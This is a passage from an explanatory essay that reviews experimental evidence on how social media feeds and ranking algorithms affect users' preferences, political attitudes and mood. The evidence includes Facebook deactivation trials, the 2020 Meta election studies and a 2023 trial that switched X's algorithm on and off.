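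The third study cannot show whether heavier social media use came before or after the change in values. People who want approval may spend more time on social media looking for it. Surveying the same people every few months could help establish the order. The effects are also small. If the researchers took the natural logarithm of time, doubling daily use would raise the conformity of a person high in self-rumination by about 0.035 points through this path.

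The later studies therefore give little support to Uysal and colleagues' explanation of the first study's results. If the need for approval raised whole countries' averages by 0.1 points within two years, we would expect some sign of it in the average British user today. Uysal and colleagues could reply that social media has by now changed everyone's values, including those of people who rarely use it, so comparing heavy and light users misses the effect. Neither of the later studies tests this possibility.

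None of the three studies separates the effect of ranking from the effects of the rest of social media. But if social comparison changes values, a value-aligned feed might weaken that effect. Marta turned achievement down in her feed, so she would see fewer posts about promotions and prizes and have fewer people to envy. Over several months, she might care less about achievement than she would have on the engagement feed, even without seeing any posts against it.

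## Experiments that paid people to leave social media

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a set time, usually a few weeks. The largest one enrolled about 35,000 people, so it could detect much smaller effects than the experiment in which people browsed for five minutes.

None of these experiments measured basic values. Most measured political attitudes, knowledge and mood, but some also measured how much people wanted to use the platform. Using Facebook may have created that desire, so those results are the most directly relevant to whether a platform changes its users' preferences.

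### How the trials work

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest trial. In August and September 2020, Meta put an invitation in the feeds of 10.6 million American Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. People who clicked on it said whether they would leave the platform for one week and for six weeks, at $25 a week. After excluding light users and people who would not leave at that price, the researchers had 19,857 participants on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram.

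The researchers randomly chose 27% of participants to stay off social media for the six weeks before the election. The other 73%, the control group, got $25 to stay off it for only the first of those weeks. Paying the control group to leave cut the difference between the groups to five weeks, but it meant that everyone went through the same process and knew they were in a study about leaving social media. People in both groups would therefore have been about equally likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

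Meta deactivated participants' accounts and used its logs to track who came back. Participants could log in again at any time, but they lost the payment if they did. On a typical day in the last five weeks, 15 to 20% of those who were supposed to stay away used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group.

Because some people came back, the plain difference between the groups understates the effect of staying away completely. The researchers therefore scaled it up, in effect like this:

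effect of staying away = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in compliance

Compliance is 1 for someone who never used the platform and 0 for someone who used it as often as the average control participant. The two Facebook groups differed by 0.87 on this measure, so dividing the 0.052 SD difference in mood by 0.87 gives an effect of 0.060 SD.

The result applies to people who would leave for $150, and they are unusual. Only about one in 530 invited Facebook users ended up in the sample. The researchers weighted their results to match Facebook's users on party, race, education and activity, but weighting can't make up for the absence of people who would never leave for $25 a week. The platform may have shaped those people's preferences the most.

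### Small effects on political attitudes

In an earlier trial, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarized.

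The table compares the two trials, with all effects in standard deviations (SD). Affective polarization is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. Issue polarization is the gap between the parties' supporters on policy questions.

| Platform and year | Difference in time away | People in the final survey | Affective polarization | Issue polarization | Well-being or mood |
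|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | 1,637 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 5 weeks | 17,802 | −0.031 (not significant) | less than 0.04 either way | +0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 5 weeks | 13,480 | −0.030 (not significant) | less than 0.04 either way | +0.041 (not significant) |

For 2020, "not significant" means not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The 95% confidence interval for affective polarization on Facebook runs from −0.062 to almost zero, so a small reduction remains plausible. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so a reduction of 0.031 SD, the midpoint of the interval, would undo about a year and a half of that growth.

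The 2020 trial did not replicate the 2018 result for issue polarization. Allcott and colleagues suggest that losing Facebook matters less before a presidential election because political information is so plentiful elsewhere. They also asked about different issues in 2020.

Leaving Facebook had clearer effects on what people did and knew. Political participation fell by 0.167 SD, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. They had lost the place where they usually posted, so this doesn't necessarily mean they cared less about politics. Their knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 SD. They may also have become slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, but that effect was not significant after correction.

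Trials in other countries have been smaller or have tested something different. An experiment by Asimovic and colleagues with 556 people in Bosnia also found that staying on Facebook kept people better informed about the news. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment*, a research summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a trial that limited people's exposure to multimedia content on the messaging app WhatsApp before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Participants remembered seeing fewer false rumours, but the accuracy of their beliefs, their political polarization and their well-being did not change significantly. So changing what people see does not always change their beliefs and attitudes, at least within a few weeks.

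A much broader trial has yet to publish its results. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to have people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants. Data collection was scheduled to run throughout 2026, and *Nature* has agreed in principle to publish the paper regardless of the results. The four main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to hostility online, attitudes toward other groups, and well-being, so this trial won't directly test basic values either.

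### A slightly better mood

Researchers in the 2020 trial also asked people how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reported an improvement of 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram. On average, this is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The gain from leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

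The control groups' mood worsened by about 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations as the election approached, so a before-and-after comparison of the people who left Facebook would probably have shown almost no change.

*Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten earlier experiments with 4,674 participants, whose breaks lasted from one day to nearly a month. They found that giving up social media had no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and that longer breaks worked no better than shorter ones.

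The two results don't really conflict. The pool has too few people to have included the 2020 trial. Even a single trial with 4,674 people in two equal groups, and no first survey, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 SD or more. In many of the pooled experiments, a high share of participants also admitted looking at their accounts when they were supposed to stay off them.

The average also depends on which studies are included. Allcott and colleagues averaged seven earlier experiments with breaks of at least a week and got an improvement of 0.11 SD, nearly twice their own estimate for Facebook. A few weeks away most likely improves mood slightly on average, but not enough for most of these trials to detect.

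### The price of staying away

Economists often measure how much people want something by asking for the smallest payment they would accept to give it up, called their willingness to accept payment. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports that participants in the 2018 trial wanted a median of $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left were slightly happier during their month away, but they still wanted a median of about $86 to stay away for another month.

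Sunstein asks why people would demand $86 to stay off Facebook for another month when the first had improved their mood. They might have started from their earlier answer and adjusted it only a little. The improvement may have been too small for them to notice or to connect with leaving Facebook. They may also value news and contact with friends enough to accept a slightly worse mood.

If recent use had created most of the desire for Facebook, a month without it should have sharply lowered the price people asked to give it up. Allcott and colleagues report that deactivation did reduce how much people valued Facebook, but the size of the fall is unclear. A fall from $100 to $86 would suggest that recent use accounts for only a small part of the desire, but the $100 median comes from the whole sample, including the 39% who asked for $102 or more and so were not eligible for the paid break.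 The people who left may have wanted less than $100 to begin with.

The form of the question also greatly affects the answer. In a national survey by Sunstein, Facebook users said they would pay a median of $5 a month to use the platform but wanted $99 a month to give it up. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but the ratio in many experiments is about two to one, and here it was about twenty to one. Sunstein suspects that some of the low offers were protests against charging for something free. When prices depend this much on how the question is asked, it is hard to say how large a change in preference a $14 difference represents.

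People's later behavior is easier to interpret. In the 2020 trial, participants could return to their accounts on 4 November and were no longer paid to stay away. From then until late December, those who had left Facebook for six weeks spent 23% less time on it than the control group, and those who had left Instagram for six weeks spent 15% less time on it. The 2018 trial also found a large and lasting drop in use.

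This shows that time away can change later choices, but it doesn't show why. People may have lost the habit of checking the app, found something better to do, or learned that they missed less than they had expected. In the 2020 trial, people who had left Facebook trusted political information on it slightly less afterwards. Allcott and colleagues suggest that time away may have made them more aware of how poor that information was. If so, they learned something that changed their beliefs about Facebook, and their tastes may have stayed the same.

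### How long a habit lasts

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a separate experiment that tried to measure habit directly. It recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use.

While the payments lasted, this group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a 39% reduction. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day, and in the three weeks after that, 12 fewer. The economists call this habit formation, meaning that using something today increases the demand for it later. In this case, using the apps less made people want them less.

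In their model, past use builds up a stock of habit, which fades by a constant proportion each period. The effect fell from 19 to 12 minutes, so 63% of it remained from one three-week period to the next. At that rate it would halve about every four and a half weeks. In the toy model of Marta's values, this would be a monthly pull of about 0.5, much stronger than the 0.05 to 0.2 in the earlier table. The figure is an estimate from real users of how quickly one preference returns toward its old level, but it rests on only two numbers, and there is no good reason to assume that a basic value would fade as fast as the habit of opening an app.

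Participants predicted the lasting effect of the payments well. But when they were told three weeks before the payments began, they barely cut their use in the meantime, although doing so would have weakened the habit and made the later reduction easier. Their response was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take habit fully into account. They seem to have known that today's use would affect what they wanted later, but to have ignored this when deciding how much to use their phones. If the same is true of values, warning users that a feed might change theirs would do little to make them more careful.

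Another randomly chosen group got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits that restricted their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. By the model's estimate, people would use these apps for 48 fewer minutes a day (31% less) if they had no trouble sticking to their plans.

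That 31% is an estimate of unwanted use, not of the share of people's desire for social media that the platforms created. In a policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that habit formation can reflect learning or an investment that benefits the user. Someone who has spent months finding good accounts to follow has better reasons to return than a newcomer. The brief also warns that the data come from 2020, before short videos became so popular, and that people can use something more than they would like and still get a lot out of it.

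### Wanting a product not to exist

People may also want a platform because everybody else is on it. Sunstein describes an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues with American college students. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for a month and $47 to leave Instagram, assuming other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave TikTok for a month, and $10 for the same with Instagram.

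Nearly two thirds of active TikTok users and almost half of active Instagram users appeared to be worse off because the platform existed. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product trap. Sunstein compares it to a party that you wish nobody had organised but may still attend, because staying away would offend your friends or leave you out.

A platform can create a preference in this way without changing anyone's tastes or values. Suppose Jan wants $59 to leave TikTok mainly because his friends arrange their weekends there. If they all moved to another app, he might leave without being paid, even though his priorities hadn't changed. This may also help explain why people who had left Facebook for a month still wanted so much money to stay off it, since their friends had kept using it.

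The students' answers varied widely around the averages, and college students may feel more pressure to join in than older people do. Sunstein concludes that many users would be happier if the platforms did not exist. The answers support only the narrower claim that many of the students would pay to get rid of the platforms for a month, because they don't measure how happy the students would be afterwards. Still, engagement data would completely miss this wish, because a student who opens TikTok every hour produces the same data whether or not she would like it to disappear.

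### Leaving a platform is not the same as changing its ranking

These trials compare using a platform (A in the causal question) with not using it (B). They measure the combined effect of losing the ranking, losing everything else on the platform, and whatever people do instead.

A combined effect of zero can result from real effects that cancel out. Suppose Facebook's ranking makes Marta 0.05 SD more hostile to the mayor's party than a chronological feed would, while seeing photos from friends who support that party makes her less hostile by the same amount. If she leaves Facebook, her hostility stays the same. If Facebook switched her to a chronological feed and she still saw her friends' photos, her hostility would fall by 0.05 SD. Other experiments in the 2020 election project changed the feed while people stayed on the platform, which is a better way to look for an effect of ranking.

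People who leave one platform also tend to spend the time on others. Allcott and colleagues found that participants who left Facebook used its app for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day and spent all of that time on other apps. Some of this time went to TikTok and YouTube, which also choose what to recommend. The trials therefore partly compare one recommender with another, and a small difference between the groups is little evidence of how either recommender compares with a value-aligned feed.

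The trials also removed only scattered individuals, so they can't capture how newspapers, politicians and friends would adapt if a whole country left Facebook.

### Weeks away and years of use

Most participants had presumably used Facebook for years before they left it for a few weeks. A deactivation trial measures how much of the platform's influence disappears in those weeks, which may be only a small part of what had built up.

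Suppose that years on a platform raised Marta's concern for security by 0.30 SD, and that 10% of the remaining increase disappears each month after she leaves. Five weeks away would lower her concern by about 0.034 SD. If the increase instead persisted in full, the trial would find no effect, even though the platform had changed her concern for security considerably.

The 2020 Facebook trial could reliably detect a change in mood of about 0.045 SD. Had it included a similarly precise values questionnaire, it would probably still have missed a change of 0.034 SD. Allcott and colleagues similarly write that any contribution of Facebook to political polarization is either small or builds up over more than five weeks.

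Studying people when a platform first arrives avoids part of this problem, because there are no effects of earlier use to undo. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005. They estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, about 40% more than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. Longer exposure might explain the larger effect, but so might the students' age or Facebook's arrival across a whole college at once. Ranking can't explain it, because Facebook had no news feed at the time.

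## The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The 2020 deactivation experiment was part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Four of the study's other trials left people on the platforms and changed what they saw. Researchers gave users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, or removed political ads. What people saw changed a lot, and those with chronological feeds also spent much less time on the platforms, but participants' political attitudes hardly changed. None of the trials measured basic values.

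### Who ran the trials

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic team and chose 15 more researchers to join it, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The team worked with Meta's own researchers. University College Dublin, where one of the study's critics works, describes Meta as the funder, but Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the academics took no money from the company. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta had agreed that it could not block any results.

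The team registered its analysis plans before it had the data, which makes it harder to look through dozens of outcomes afterwards and report the one that happens to look interesting.

Meta recruited people through invitations in their feeds, as in the deactivation experiment. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report that of 14.6 million people invited on Facebook, 193,880 agreed to take part and 75,276 completed the first full survey. Participants earned $5 for that survey and $20 for the one after the election. They learned from the consent form that the study might change their experience of the platform, but not how, so they would have found it hard to guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

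The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American who used it at least once a month, so the researchers weighted the survey results to match the wider population of users.

Meta recorded what participants saw and did on the platforms, and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. An archive at the University of Michigan now holds the data with names removed. University researchers can apply to use it, but only to study elections or to check the published results.

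### What changed in the feeds

| Trial | Platform | Length | Main change in what people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half |
| No reshared posts | Facebook | 3 months | Much less political news, and a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of content from friends |
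| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Facebook | 3 months | These posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw |
| No political ads | Facebook and Instagram | 6 weeks | Ads fell to zero, from weekly averages of 23 on Facebook and 6.2 on Instagram |

The chronological trial is the closest of the four to a test of ranking, because it replaced the platform's personalised order with the newest posts first. But people also used the platforms much less, and spent 36% more time on TikTok (about two extra hours over the whole study) and 20% more on YouTube (about six extra hours). The trial therefore tested the combined effect of a new order, less scrolling and more exposure to other recommenders. Iyer puts the fall in time at 73%, which is probably a misreading, because the control group used Facebook 73% more than typical users did.

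About 23,000 Facebook users took part in the reshares trial, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that people without reshares saw less political news, from both trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. Their time on Facebook fell by about 5%, from 73% above the average user's to 64% above it. They also knew less about recent news, although it is uncertain whether this would hold for Facebook users in general.

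In the like-minded trial, which had 23,377 participants, Meta's software estimated the political leaning of each user and of each friend, page and group. It then ranked all posts from sources on the user's own side lower in the feed, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. On a typical day, treated participants saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. Political posts make up about 7% of what the median Facebook user sees, so if the 51 missing posts were typical, only three or four of them were about politics.

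Less than half of the replacement posts came from sources on the other political side, and the rest came from sources without a clear leaning. Total time on Facebook did not change significantly.

Users liked and clicked on a slightly smaller share of the opposing posts they saw (a fall of 0.06 SD), and commented on and shared a larger share of the like-minded posts (a rise of 0.13 SD). If seeing more of something makes people like it more, as in the models of preference change, users should have become more willing to engage with the other side. Nyhan and colleagues attribute the results to people's tendency to seek out content they agree with.

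The two groups were responding to different posts, which could also explain the result even if their preferences did not change. Moving like-minded posts down removes the less interesting ones first, leaving those most likely to interest the user. The additional opposing posts are ones that the usual ranking had scored as less interesting.

The advertising trial had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Most presidential ads reached people who already supported the party that paid for them. On Facebook, 46% of these ads asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. The researchers had planned to continue the trial into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped running political ads on Election Day.

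### How large an effect could they have missed?

None of the four trials found a significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization or the other main political attitudes. How much we can conclude from this depends on how precise the estimates are.

In the like-minded trial, seven of the eight main estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth was a 0.056 SD increase (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.111) in how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology. If the effect is real, seeing fewer like-minded posts made people slightly more partisan, the opposite of what reformers would hope for. But it was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

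Nyhan and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction on all eight outcomes. For the seven with more precise estimates, including affective polarization, the limit is about 0.1 SD. An effect of that size would equal nearly five years of growth in affective polarization at the average American rate since 1978. The trial therefore makes it very unlikely that like-minded posts were keeping polarization far higher from week to week than it would otherwise be, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if it built up year after year.

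They also write that the trial could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD in the sample. The 0.1 SD limit is much wider, probably because it applies to Facebook users in general. Estimating the effect for all users requires weighting some participants much more heavily than others, which makes the estimate noisier.

The advertising trial was more precise. Its 95% confidence intervals exclude effects above 0.043 SD on knowledge, both kinds of polarization, political participation and belief that the election was legitimate. For opinions of Donald Trump, the limit is 0.024 SD.

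The two trials led by Guess found no significant effects on polarization either. The reshares trial was about the same size as the like-minded trial and used the same surveys and similar weighting, so it was probably about as precise. I would not read its null result as evidence against an effect of 0.05 SD.

An effect too small for these trials to detect can still matter. Allcott and colleagues calculate that their results are consistent with $1,000 of Facebook ads gaining a presidential candidate up to 30 net votes. An earlier study estimated that the same amount spent on television ads gained about six. The Facebook ads could therefore have been worth buying, even though removing them had no detectable effect on any political outcome.

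Nyhan and colleagues also tested whether the effects differed between groups, such as liberals and conservatives. They made 272 planned comparisons, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But each comparison is less precise than the overall result, so there could still be modest differences.

### None of the outcomes was a basic value

| Trial | Main survey outcomes |
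|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Affective and issue polarization, knowledge of the election and the news, political participation |
| No reshared posts | Polarization, knowledge, belief in factual claims, trust in media and institutions, support for political violence |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Affective polarization, ideological extremity, agreement with one's own side about issues, groups and candidates, beliefs about election fraud, views of the electoral system, respect for election norms |
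| No political ads | Affective and issue polarization, knowledge, perceived legitimacy of the election, participation, opinion of Trump, turnout, vote choice |

These are attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, though a few are related to basic values. Someone who values obeying rules will probably respect election norms more, and someone who values equality will probably have different views on racial justice. But respect for election norms can also fall because a person comes to believe that the other side cheated.

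Issue polarization scores are particularly poor at detecting a change in values. In the advertising trial, a person's score rises as her opinions move closer to her party's typical positions. Suppose a feed made everybody care more about equality. Democrats would move toward their party's usual position on racial justice and Republicans would move away from theirs, so the average score might stay the same.

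Allcott and colleagues also checked whether opinions overall had moved toward the Republican side, and detected no change. That check would detect a general shift toward equality if it affected people's views on policy, but not if it affected only their private lives, such as how much time they spent looking after a parent.

The project was a missed opportunity to measure changes in basic values. By the earlier calculation, a trial needs about 11,150 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.03 SD in a basic value, and the like-minded trial had roughly 11,700. The weighting would have made an estimate for all Facebook users less precise. Still, the short version of Schwartz's questionnaire would have taken participants only a few minutes and given researchers the first good estimate of whether the mix of sources in a feed affects basic values.

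A positive result would have been hard to interpret because people in the like-minded trial answered the final surveys while their feeds were still different. A change in their values could have been value activation rather than lasting change, and no later survey checked whether differences lasted after their feeds returned to normal.

The like-minded trial also tested the opposite of what most value-aligned feeds would do. Ranking Marta's feed by her own values would probably show her more posts from people like her. Nyhan and colleagues reduced such posts for ethical reasons, and they warn that adding them could increase polarization even if removing them does little to reduce it. People who have heard an argument many times don't forget it when they start seeing it less often.

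### Was the usual feed really usual?

After the election, Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that the paper on the chronological feed did not account for these changes, which they argue reduced misinformation in the control group's feed. The trial had therefore partly tested an emergency version of the algorithm, but readers could conclude from it that Facebook's normal algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

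Other evidence from the project supports their concern. Iyer describes a study of how posts spread on Facebook. It found that views of large misinformation cascades fell to almost zero in the two weeks before the election, around the time Meta was introducing its emergency measures.

The comparison between the two groups is still fair, because people were assigned to them at random and both groups lived through the same weeks. However, the objection does change the meaning of B in the causal question. B was supposed to be Facebook's ordinary ranking, but for part of the trial it was a cleaner version.

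This matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources. Its effect on the attitude results is harder to predict. A normal feed with more false claims might have polarized the control group more, which would have made the chronological feed look better by comparison. The trial can't rule this out, but people in the reshares trial saw considerably less content from untrustworthy sources than their control group did, and their attitudes didn't change significantly either.

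### Can a company help to study itself?

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. Iyer reports that Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". Wagner also concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent.

These two judgements are compatible. The academics' control over the data analysis protects the findings from Meta's influence. It does less to protect the choice of questions, and Meta was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods.

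The academics also relied on Meta's software to identify which users were conservative and which posts were political or uncivil. Errors in these labels would leave the treatment and control groups comparable, but they could make the change in the feed weaker than it looked. For example, if the software often mistook liberals for conservatives, those users would have seen fewer conservative posts instead of fewer liberal ones.

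According to University College Dublin, Bagchi and colleagues raise another problem. Registering a study in advance tells the company what the researchers will be looking for, and the company can then change its algorithm during the study without announcing it. These sources contain no evidence that Meta made its emergency changes to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to limit false claims after the election. But outside researchers would find it hard to tell whether a change was meant to influence a study. Requiring the company to log every major ranking change during a trial would help, without researchers having to keep their plans secret.

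A trial of value-aligned ranking would face the same difficulty if it relied on a platform to reach enough people and their phones.

### A short trial in an unusual autumn

Political opinions may have been unusually hard to change in autumn 2020 because the campaign was everywhere, most people had already chosen a side, and a few Facebook posts were a small part of what they heard. Nyhan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their results. Allcott and colleagues think ads might have more effect earlier in a campaign or in less polarized elections.

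But people's political choices were not completely fixed, so the feeds could have influenced them. In the control group of the deactivation experiment, about 20% reported voting differently in November from how they had said in September they would, though some may have decided not to vote.

The objection may apply less to basic values, because most people had not spent months publicly defending how much they cared about novelty or achievement. But a pandemic and a bitter election were already reminding everyone of security on every channel, so any reminders from the feed would have added little.

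Three months is also short, and the survey results in the like-minded trial reflect only about nine weeks of exposure. Participants answered one survey six to eight weeks after their feeds changed and another after 11 to 13 weeks, and the researchers averaged the two when they had both.

This matters more if the effect builds up slowly. In the toy model with a monthly pull of 0.1, an effect reaches about a fifth of its final size after two months. If attitudes behaved that way, a limit of 0.1 SD at nine weeks would allow an eventual effect of about 0.5 SD. I doubt the true effect is nearly that large, because most of the estimates were close to zero, but the trials can't rule it out without an assumption about what happens later.

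As in the deactivation trials, years of earlier use may also have had effects that a few months could not undo. Nyhan and colleagues checked for this and found no evidence that the experiment's effect depended on people's age or when they joined Facebook.

That result is only weakly reassuring. Someone who joined in 2016 had still used Facebook for four years, which may be long enough for most of the effect to have happened. People who joined late also differ from early users in other ways. A later experiment on X tested the effect of earlier exposure more directly by switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

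### When everyone else keeps the old feed

The like-minded trial changed the feeds of about 11,700 of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook every month, or roughly one user in 20,000. An author with 1,000 followers most likely had none in the treatment group, and so had no reason to write differently.

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that ranking changes what there is to read over time, because it gives some messages a larger audience and the people who post learn which messages spread. A ranking system could therefore seriously harm public debate even if trials found that it had little direct effect on individual users' beliefs. The essay is a commentary that gives a reason to look for such effects but does not estimate their size.

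A trial that randomizes individuals can't detect effects that reach both the treatment and control groups. If ten years of engagement ranking have made politicians angrier on Facebook, people with a chronological feed still see their angrier posts. Comparing these people with the control group measures the effect of showing the same posts in a different order.

This can be added to the earlier notation. Write V(A, B) for Marta's weight on a value when she has feed A and everyone else has feed B. The full effect of switching the whole platform from B to A then has two parts:

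V(A, A) − V(B, B) = [V(A, B) − V(B, B)] + [V(A, A) − V(A, B)]

The 2020 trials estimated the kind of effect in the first bracket, but on attitudes rather than values. The second bracket is the additional change in Marta's values when everyone else switches too. Suppose her weight on caring is 4.50 with the old feed and 4.52 when she alone gets a feed that promotes caring. If the whole platform then switches and her friends begin to post more about looking after one another, her weight on caring might reach 4.60. A trial would have measured only 0.02 of the full 0.10 increase, or a fifth.

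The second part could also be negative. Once authors learn that posts about caring get a bigger audience, some will film themselves giving money to homeless people. This might put Marta off so much that her weight on caring falls to 4.45. The trial's estimate would then be wrong in direction as well as size. Similarly, if a whole platform switched to a chronological feed, authors who wanted to stay at the top would have a reason to post more often, whatever the quality.

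Iyer points out that many people in the chronological trial saw posts by friends who still had the algorithmic feed. If the algorithm showed a friend an infuriating article and he posted about it, his post could then appear in a chronological feed too. The ranking therefore still indirectly influenced what people in the treatment group saw, which would make the two groups more alike and push the estimated effect toward zero.

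Social norms are another possible route, because people learn how to argue online partly by watching others. A user whose own feed becomes calmer may still insult people in the comments because everyone else there does. If the whole platform became calmer, insults might look out of place, and people might behave differently without anyone persuading them.

To measure these effects, researchers would have to switch whole communities to a new feed and compare them with communities that kept the old one. Separate countries or language groups would work best, because people in one would rarely see posts from another. But there are few of them, and a local scandal or election could affect one and not another. *The Great American Values Test* had this problem because it used just two television markets. A platform could use dozens of regions instead, but people on the old feed would then have more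 contact with people on the new one.

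## Switching X's algorithm on and off

Meta's chronological-feed trial showed what happens when people lose an algorithm they may have used for years. A trial on X in summer 2023 tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching it on moved people's opinions on current political issues to the right, while switching it off didn't move them back. The trial measured political attitudes and well-being, but not basic values.

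### Two trials in one

The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the trial. X offered two feeds at the time. "For you", the default, showed posts chosen by the algorithm, including many from accounts the user didn't follow. "Following" showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

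The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and answer the second survey. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithm and 626 stayed. Among those who had started on the algorithm, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

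The table gives the effect, in standard deviations (SD), of each switch compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. A positive number for a political attitude means a more conservative position.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (p = 0.014) | −0.06 (p = 0.081) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 (p = 0.004) | +0.02 (p = 0.453) |
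| Policy priorities | +0.11 (p = 0.016) | +0.04 (p = 0.150) |
| Seeing the investigations into Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 (p = 0.026) | 0.00 (p = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (p = 0.007) | +0.01 (p = 0.773) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (p = 0.824) | 0.00 (p = 0.883) |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (p = 0.344) | +0.01 (p = 0.632) |

The researchers also give some of these results in percentage points. Switching the algorithm on raised people's average score for holding Republican priorities, such as immigration, inflation and crime, by 4.7 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

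The null result for partisanship and affective polarization is fairly precise. Its p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03 SD for the effect of switching the algorithm on. If the 0.12 SD estimate for opinions about the news is right, the algorithm moved those opinions at least three times as much as party feeling. Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about the other side just after reading tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking. Those momentary reactions apparently didn't add up to a measurable change in party feeling over seven weeks on X.

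Basic values might be at least as hard to change as party feeling. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the communication researcher Judith Möller says that media usually affect which issues people find important and are less likely to affect political values. With about 600 people in each group, the switching-on comparison could have reliably detected only changes of about 0.13 SD or more in a basic value, even with a good questionnaire at the start and end.

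Republicans and independents seem to account for the average shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. Yet the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%), so the amount of exposure can't fully explain the difference. The pattern fits Bardi and Goodwin's expectation that persuasion works best on people who already lean toward the message.

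### Accounts that outlast the algorithm

To find out what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The drop in news was much larger than the rise in conservative posts, but the trial can't show which change moved people's opinions.

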